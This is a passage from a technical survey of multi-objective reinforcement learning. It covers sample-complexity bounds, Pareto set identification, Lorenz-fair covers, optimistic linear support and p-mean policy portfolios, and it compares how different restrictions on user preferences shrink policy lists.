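Wu and colleagues also state a lower bound with the factor min(m, S), which would rule out a logarithmic dependence on m for learning by episodes. Wang points out that a lemma in the proof fails when the weights add up to 1. Every action in the construction is then within 2ε/m of the others, so with two or more objectives, a learner with no data would be accurate enough. The upper bound of Wu and colleagues still holds, but the lower bound no longer shows that it is close to the best possible.

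For a finite list of m known rewards, a factor logarithmic in m is enough even when the data comes from episodes. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of about SAH³ log(m)/ε² episodes. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of its performance on each reward, and runs more episodes for the rewards where the two estimates differ most. The guarantee covers only the listed rewards. Adding a grid of weighted sums to the list would bring back the factor of m.

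Their bound also holds for every ε up to H, while earlier bounds had an extra term that could exceed the main term. With 100 states, five actions and H = 10, the extra term in one earlier bound is larger than the main term unless ε is below 10⁻¹¹. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) reduced the extra term, which raised this threshold to 0.001, and Chen and Zhang removed the term.

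At the other extreme, called reward-free exploration, the rewards may be unspecified until the learner has finished collecting data, so the data must be sufficient for every possible reward. The best algorithms need about S²AH³/ε² episodes, and Ridel and Cohen proved that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors when transitions can change from step to step. The extra factor of S arises because the learner must estimate the probability of every next state, whereas for one known reward it only needs to estimate the average value of the next state.

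The table gives the main term of each bound as a multiple of SAH³/ε². The last column is for 100 states and ten objectives.

| Work | What the data must serve | Unit | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Value estimates for all weighted sums | Queries | m | 10 |
| Wang | Policies for all weighted sums | Queries | min(S, log(em)) | 3.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Policies for all weighted sums | Episodes | min(m, S) | 10 |
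| Chen and Zhang | Policies for m known rewards | Episodes | log m | 2.3 |
| Ridel and Cohen | Policies for every reward | Episodes | S | 100 |

Knowing the objectives in advance therefore helps, even if the weights are unknown. With ten objectives and 100 states, preparing for every possible reward would take roughly 30 times as much data as preparing for every weighted sum of the objectives, if the two factors hold under the same kind of access.

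### What a guarantee for weighted sums omits

Wang counts queries but not computing time. The omission is probably minor, because each query requires solving only one ordinary Markov decision process. Finding a nearby average reward is also easy, because the random draw in the first step of the proof succeeds at least half the time and the program can check the result.

The theorem provides a rule instead of a list of policies. To give a committee a list, the planner has to run the rule on a range of weights, and the theorem does not establish how few weights are enough.

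A more serious limitation is that maximizing a weighted sum never selects some deterministic trade-offs, however much data the learner has. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that its own guarantee for language models has the same limit. In the three-decision chain, a rule that returns only the two extreme policies meets the guarantee with zero error.

A simple concentration argument shows that, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms, about H⁴S log(A)/ε² queries per state and action are enough to estimate the values of all stationary deterministic policies within ε at once. The factor S log(A) is the logarithm of A^S, the maximum number of such policies. If the values are estimated this accurately, a cover of the estimated front with additive tolerance δ covers the true front within δ + 2ε. More data can make the 2ε term as small as needed, but finding such a cover is NP-hard even when the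 model is known exactly.

### Choosing among options with noisy results

The computational obstacle disappears when there is only one decision to make. Suppose a researcher wants to compare 20 vaccination strategies on several immune markers and find the best trade-offs with as few trials as possible. Each trial tests one strategy and gives a noisy result for every marker. Statisticians call the options "arms" and the task Pareto set identification. Each arm has an unknown mean vector, and the Pareto set contains the arms whose mean vectors are on the front, including any that no weighted sum would select.

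Finding the exact set can take a very large number of samples, because telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² of them. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, therefore define an (ε₁, ε₂)-cover. It is a set of arms that meets two conditions:

- No arm beats a member of the set by more than ε₁ on every objective.
- For every Pareto-optimal arm left out, some member comes within ε₂ of it on every objective.

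The first condition excludes clearly inferior arms, and the second requires the usual additive cover. If the arms are the eight policies of the three-decision chain, the set (2, 7), (5, 4), (7, 2) meets both conditions with ε₁ = 0 and any ε₂ above 1.

Their algorithm, Adaptive Pareto Exploration, keeps a confidence interval for the difference between every two arms on each objective. In each round it picks the unconfirmed arm that looks most likely to be optimal, and the rival most likely to dominate it. It then samples whichever of the two it has sampled less. It stops when the intervals show that every arm meets at least one of these conditions:

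- It is optimal within ε₁.
- Another arm dominates it.
- A confirmed arm comes within ε₂ of it on every objective.

The algorithm returns the confirmed arms. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, they form an (ε₁, ε₂)-cover.

The proven bound on the number of samples is roughly the sum of 1/max(Δ, ε₁)² over the arms, where Δ measures how hard it is to classify an arm. The bound improves as ε₁ increases but does not depend on ε₂. Increasing ε₂ alone does not always reduce the number of samples needed. For example, if two optimal arms have identical means and ε₁ is zero, the algorithm can never confirm either arm from the intervals, so it keeps sampling.

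In experiments by Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, raising ε₂ from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the average number of samples by up to 86%, and the returned sets still contained more than 90% of the optimal arms. The experiments used 2,000 random problems with five arms, two objectives and all means between 0 and 1, with ε₁ set to zero.

They also compared the algorithm with an earlier one that samples all remaining arms equally and eliminates them one by one. The table shows the average number of samples for random problems with five arms and ε₁ = 0.005.

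| Objectives | Optimal arms, on average | To find one optimal arm | To find the whole set | Whole set, earlier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 811 | 150,844 | 190,625 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 214 | 124,001 | 157,584 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 119 | 20,336 | 27,270 |

The new algorithm needed 20% to 25% fewer samples. More objectives made these problems easier, probably because an arm is optimal if it beats each rival on at least one objective. The confidence intervals in these tests were narrower than the theory requires, but the observed error rate stayed below the 10% target.

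The vaccine example comes from COV-BOOST, a Covid-19 booster trial with 2,883 participants. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert used its published averages for three immune markers to simulate 20 strategies, two of which were Pareto-optimal. Finding those two took far fewer samples than finding them and showing that the other 18 were worse. A researcher who only needs a few candidates for the next trial can therefore stop sampling much earlier.

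Later algorithms come close to the theoretical minimum number of samples when the allowed probability of error is very small. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) adds hard limits, such as a minimum antibody response. It shows that first finding the arms that meet the limits and then comparing them can take far more samples than necessary. For example, it could take thousands of samples to decide whether a borderline arm meets a limit, when a few would show that a better arm meets it. The paper's algorithm checks the limits and compares the arms at the same time, and gives a reason for rejecting each arm.

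### Learning from similar designs

These methods have to try every arm at least once, which is impractical in chip design, where evaluating one design can take days. *ε-PAL* (Zuluaga, Krause and Püschel, 2016) presents an early method that predicts results for untried designs. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar performance for similar designs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

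For each design, the program keeps a box that should contain its true values, and it repeats these steps:

1. Update the boxes using the results so far.
2. Discard designs whose best plausible values are within ε of another design's worst plausible values, while making sure that some remaining design still covers each one.
3. Accept a design if no remaining design could plausibly beat it by more than ε on every objective.
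4. Evaluate the design with the largest box among those not discarded.

The program stops when it has accepted or discarded every design. It can accept designs it never evaluated. The tolerance can differ between objectives, so an engineer can set it in watts for power and in square millimetres for chip area.

Zuluaga and colleagues tested the method on two hardware design problems and one set of compiler settings. It usually needed 30% to 70% fewer evaluations than ParEGO, an established method, to reach the same accuracy. But the guarantee depends on how well the statistical model fits. If a small change to a design can cause a jump in performance that the model does not account for, the true values may lie outside the boxes, and the program may discard a design needed for the cover.

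## Can the cover be smaller when something is known about the preferences?

A cover of the whole front has to suit every user who prefers more of each objective to less, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit on asking users what they want. If two people have arbitrary increasing utility functions, finding an outcome with the highest total utility can take communication exponential in the number of objectives. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the number of comparisons they have to make grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of objectives.

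Users often share some preference, such as a wish for a fair balance. A planner who knows this can leave out policies that no user would choose.

### Preferring a fair balance

Suppose the objectives are benefits to different people, all measured on the same scale. The transfer principle from welfare economics holds that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the total stays the same and the gap between them does not widen. For example, a transfer of 4 turns (14, 6) into (10, 10), so (10, 10) is better. Together with Pareto dominance, the principle can also rank vectors with different totals. A transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), which (11, 11) dominates, so (11, 11) is better than (12, 9).

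Lorenz dominance combines the two rules. To get the Lorenz vector of x, sort its components from smallest to largest, as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍d₎, and take running totals:

L(x) = (x₍₁₎, x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎, …, x₍₁₎ + … + x₍d₎)

A vector x Lorenz-dominates y if its Lorenz vector L(x) Pareto-dominates L(y). For example, (10, 10) Lorenz-dominates (14, 6) because its Lorenz vector, (10, 20), Pareto-dominates (6, 20), the Lorenz vector of (14, 6).

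In the three-decision chain, every policy's components add up to 9, so the Lorenz vectors run from (1, 9) to (4, 9). Only (4, 5) and (5, 4) are not Lorenz-dominated. They have the same Lorenz vector, so either can replace the other.

Fairness removes so many policies here because value can move between objectives without lowering the total. Perny and colleagues also construct a chain in which each unit the worse-off objective gains takes two units from the other. A more balanced policy then has a lower total, and Lorenz dominance cannot rank it against a less balanced one. Every policy on that front is Lorenz-optimal, so the number of fair policies is still exponential. A very unequal policy can also remain Lorenz-optimal. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, give the example of (8,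 0) and (3, 4), whose Lorenz vectors, (0, 8) and (3, 7), do not dominate each other.

### Covering the fair policies

A Lorenz cover contains, for every Lorenz-optimal x, some y with (1 + ε)L(y) ≥ L(x) in every component. Any ordinary multiplicative cover is also a Lorenz cover, because if (1 + ε)y ≥ x, then sorting both sides and taking running totals preserves the inequality, and L((1 + ε)y) equals (1 + ε)L(y). The planner can therefore compute an ordinary cover and delete the members that others Lorenz-dominate, though most of the computation may go into policies that it then deletes.

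Perny and colleagues avoid this by laying the logarithmic grid over the Lorenz vectors instead. For each corner η of the grid, a linear program over the visit counts maximises the sum of all objectives, subject to Lₖ ≥ ηₖ for k = 1, …, d − 1. The k smallest values add up to at least ηₖ exactly when every group of k values adds up to at least ηₖ, so these constraints can be written linearly even though sorting is not a linear operation. With three objectives, this takes three limits on single values and three on pairs. The number of groups grows exponentially with d, so Perny and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace these limits with about d² extra variables and constraints.

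The Lorenz grid also has fewer cells to search. For three objectives with values up to 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary grid has 97³ = 912,673 cells. The Lorenz grid has 97, 104 and 109 intervals on its axes, because the second and third running totals can reach 20,000 and 30,000. Running totals never decrease, so Perny and colleagues divide the product of the three numbers by 3! = 6, which gives about 183,000 cells. (The paper prints 941,192 for the ordinary grid and 186,935 for the Lorenz grid, which do not match its formulas.) This is only a rough count, since 219,996 cells have coordinates in ascending order. Many of those are also empty, because the two smallest values always add up to at least twice the smallest.

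On the random three-objective models at ε = 0.05, the method that starts by computing an ordinary cover took 266 seconds, and the direct method took 5.4 seconds. A fivefold reduction in cells can explain only part of this 49-fold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from skipping corners that an earlier solution already meets, which works well when the fair policies lie close together.

The next table shows the size of four Lorenz covers for the chain in which balance is costly. Its front has 2³⁰ points.

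| Tolerance ε | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid cover, then delete | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Smallest ordinary cover, then delete | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Lorenz grid cover | 17 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Smallest Lorenz cover | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The direct grid method is faster but does not give a smaller cover. The greedy method for two objectives gives the smallest covers. At ε = 0.2, one policy is enough. The sum of the two objectives varies by a factor of only 1.2 along the front, so the most balanced policy is close enough to all the others.

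A Lorenz cover guarantees at least 1/(1 + ε) of the optimum to anyone who judges by the smallest value, the sum, or any weighted sum that gives more weight to whoever is worse off. Economists call this last kind a generalised Gini welfare function. It is a sum of Lorenz components with non-negative weights, so if every component is within a factor of 1 + ε, the sum is too.

Michailidis and colleagues apply Lorenz dominance to deep learning to plan transport lines in Xi'an for up to ten groups of residents, defined by local house prices. With ten groups, a network trained with Pareto dominance returned more than 60 policies, while the basic Lorenz version returned fewer than ten. No theorem bounds what either set of policies leaves out.

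They also let the user relax the fairness requirement with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The program compares λσ(x) + (1 − λ)L(x), where σ(x) is the sorted vector. On the three-decision chain, any λ above zero brings back all eight policies. Combining λ with a tolerance makes the change gradual. At λ = 0.1, for example, (4, 5) alone covers the chain within 3.5%.

### Weighted sums

If every user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the planner needs only a convex coverage set or an approximation of one. Optimistic linear support (OLS) builds such a set by solving one single-objective problem at a time. A policy's score is a linear function of the weights, so the best score among the policies found so far forms a surface of flat pieces. The pieces meet at "corner weights", where policies tie. Hsien-Te Cheng proved in 1988 that the largest possible improvement is always at a corner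 weight, so OLS has to test only those.

OLS picks the corner with the most room for improvement. Like the program of Forejt and colleagues, it bounds the possible improvement using the problems already solved.

The altered chain from the discussion of corner-walking shows the benefit of stopping early. Its values are (1, 9.7), (2, 8.6), (3, 7.3), (4, 6.2), (5, 4.5), (6, 3.4), (7, 2.1) and (8, 1). Like SPLIT, OLS first finds the two ends and then (4, 6.2). This creates two new corner weights, and the three results so far are enough to prove that the list achieves at least 98% of the best possible score at both. A planner who accepts a 2% loss can stop after three runs of the solver, while the exact search takes seven.

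Checking the corners is enough for all the weights between them. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so between corners it cannot rise above a straight line through its values at the corners. The list's score is linear between corners, so if the list achieves a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum at every corner, it achieves that fraction between them too.

Exact planners are often too slow for large models. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues (2014), in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, therefore allow a planner that achieves only a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum. Their version of OLS raises its estimate of what is possible to allow for the planner's error. It stops when no corner could improve by more than a fraction ε of its highest possible score. They prove that it stops after finitely many calls and that the list is within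 ε of optimal for every weighted sum. (The printed linear program adds ε to each score, which suits an absolute error. For the relative error in the theorem, it should divide by 1 − ε.)

They tested the method on 12 road-maintenance problems that trade off cost against traffic delays. The table shows averages for different time limits on each call to the planner.

| Time per call | Total time | Largest loss | Solved optimally |
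|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 2,391 s | 0 | 100% |
| 20 s | 166 s | 39 | 42% |
| 10 s | 65 s | 56 | 33% |
| 1 s | 20 s | 66 | 17% |
| 0.01 s | 9 s | 325 | 0% |

The approximate runs were 14 to 278 times faster, but their losses are in absolute units, which makes it hard to tell how serious they are. The planner, a random tree search, has no known error bound, so the theorem does not apply to these runs. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines OLS with deep Q-learning and notes that no upper bound on the error is available there either.

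Saving calls matters most when each one takes a lot of computation. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build short lists of language models, and each call may require fine-tuning a model. In one test with four objectives, their grid had 14,911 weight vectors. The program used convexity and other bounds to skip most of them, fine-tuned 11 or 12 models and kept five.

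Their proven limit on the size of the list is much weaker and still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. For four objectives and a relative tolerance of 20%, it is about 86 million if the smallest nonzero weight on the grid is 1% of the largest. If each user cares about only a small, fixed number of objectives, the limit is polynomial in the total number of objectives.

### Portfolios for welfare functions

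People who agree that a policy should be fair may still disagree about how much efficiency to give up for it. The generalised p-mean expresses this disagreement in one number, p. For N positive values it is

f(x, p) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

At p = 1, f is the ordinary average. As p falls, low values count for more. f approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the smallest value as p goes to −∞. In the altered chain, (1, 9.7) has the highest average, (4, 6.2) has the highest geometric mean, and (5, 4.5) has the highest minimum.

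Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a "portfolio" that contains, for every p up to 1, a policy achieving at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean. The algorithm uses the fact that the p-mean of a fixed vector never falls as p rises:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α). For any lower p, the p-mean is so close to the minimum that the policy found here is good enough.
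2. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search by repeated halving for a higher value q such that this policy is good enough for everything between p and q.
4. Move to q and repeat from step 2, until q reaches 1.

The search in step 3 does not have to check every value between p and q. If the policy's score at some a is at least α times the optimum at q, the policy is good enough for the whole interval from a to q, because its score can only rise over that interval and the optimum there cannot exceed the optimum at q.

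On the altered chain with α = 0.9, the algorithm starts at p ≈ −6.6 and finds (5, 4.5). It then jumps to p ≈ 0.53, finds (4, 6.2), and stops with those two policies.

Each jump, except possibly the last, raises the optimal score by a factor of at least 1/√α. If the highest possible reward is κ times the lowest, the optimal score can rise by at most a factor of κ in total. The portfolio therefore contains at most about 2 ln κ / ln(1/α) policies, regardless of the number of objectives. For κ = 100 and α = 0.9, this is fewer than 90 policies.

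Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on aid for 12 neighbourhood clusters after a disaster, health workers' calls to mothers in India, and a taxi serving four routes. The table shows the lowest fraction of the optimum that the algorithm's portfolios reached over the values of p they checked, and the same figure for portfolios of equal size built from random values of p.

| Problem | Policies | Lowest fraction | Random p | Problems solved |
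|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 9 |
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 62 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 7 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 144 |

In all three tests the program chose from a finite set of policies trained in advance, so these fractions compare the portfolio with the best policy in that set, which may not be the best policy overall. Inexact training can also break the guarantee. One taxi portfolio with a target of 0.9 reached only 0.87.

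When each problem takes a lot of computation to solve, a simpler heuristic can be used. It solves one problem per policy and always splits the interval of p that looks worst. With five policies it reached 0.921 on disaster aid, but it has no guarantee.

### Users who do not fit

All these reductions in size come from leaving out policies that some other user might want. The next table compares the smallest lists of deterministic policies for the altered chain at a tolerance of 10%. The last two columns show the fraction of the optimum that each of two different users would get.

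| Preferences the list must serve | Smallest list | User who values only the first objective | User who judges by the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All increasing utilities that scale | All eight policies | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted sums | (1, 9.7), (8, 1) | 100% | 22% |
| Lorenz dominance or p-means | (4, 6.2), (5, 4.5) | 63% | 100% |

Each short list is also an ordinary cover of the whole front, but at a looser tolerance of 3.5 for the weighted-sum list and 0.6 for the fair list. The utility guarantee for ordinary covers therefore ensures that every user whose utility scales with the values gets at least 22% of the optimum from the first list and 63% from the second. A planner who can compute or bound this tolerance can thus limit how much of the optimum such a user could lose because of a restriction.

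Without that calculation, the loss can be very large. Suppose a front consists of (100, 1) and (1, 100). Both have the same Lorenz vector and the same p-means, so a fair list may keep only the first, which leaves someone who values the second objective with 1% of what was achievable. Fair lists do guarantee everyone a minimum. A Lorenz cover includes a policy whose every objective is at least 1/(1 + ε) of the highest achievable minimum, and a p-mean portfolio guarantees a fraction α of it. Fair lists also make little sense when the objectives have different units, because minutes and euros can't be meaningfully sorted together.

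The weighted-sum list has no such minimum for deterministic policies. As the number of decisions in the chain grows, the share of the best minimum that the list's two extreme policies achieve shrinks towards zero. Allowing mixtures of the list's policies removes the problem. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies optimal for generalised Gini functions stay in the convex coverage set. This requires the achievable values to form a convex set, since weighted sums can otherwise miss the fairest policy. Even then, the fairest policy may be a mixture of the set's members.

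Even with randomisation, the user has to pick the right mixture. In *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Perny and Weng (2010) optimised a single weighted sum on 100 random navigation problems and got a poorly balanced policy in most of them. When they instead minimised the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, they got balanced results every time.

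Assuming a narrower range of weights has a similar drawback. Roijers and colleagues tested a second algorithm that concentrates on weights the planner considers likely. Under the assumption that cost mattered at least as much as traffic delay, it reduced the largest loss from 52 to 43 for users whose weights fit that assumption, but the largest loss over all weights rose from 52 to 71.

Some evidence suggests that weighted sums describe real preferences well. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare possible outcomes of a heart transplant policy and fitted weights to about 40 answers per person. Language models that also read the participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than the fitted weights did. This comparison did not include fairness-based formulas such as the p-mean, so it does not show that weighted sums are the best simple model.

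A planner who is unsure which restriction applies can combine the lists. Adding the two extreme policies of the altered chain to the fair pair gives four policies, half as many as the full 10% cover. With these four, both users in the table get their optimum. The four also cover the whole front within 40%, so any user whose utility scales gets at least 71% of the optimum.
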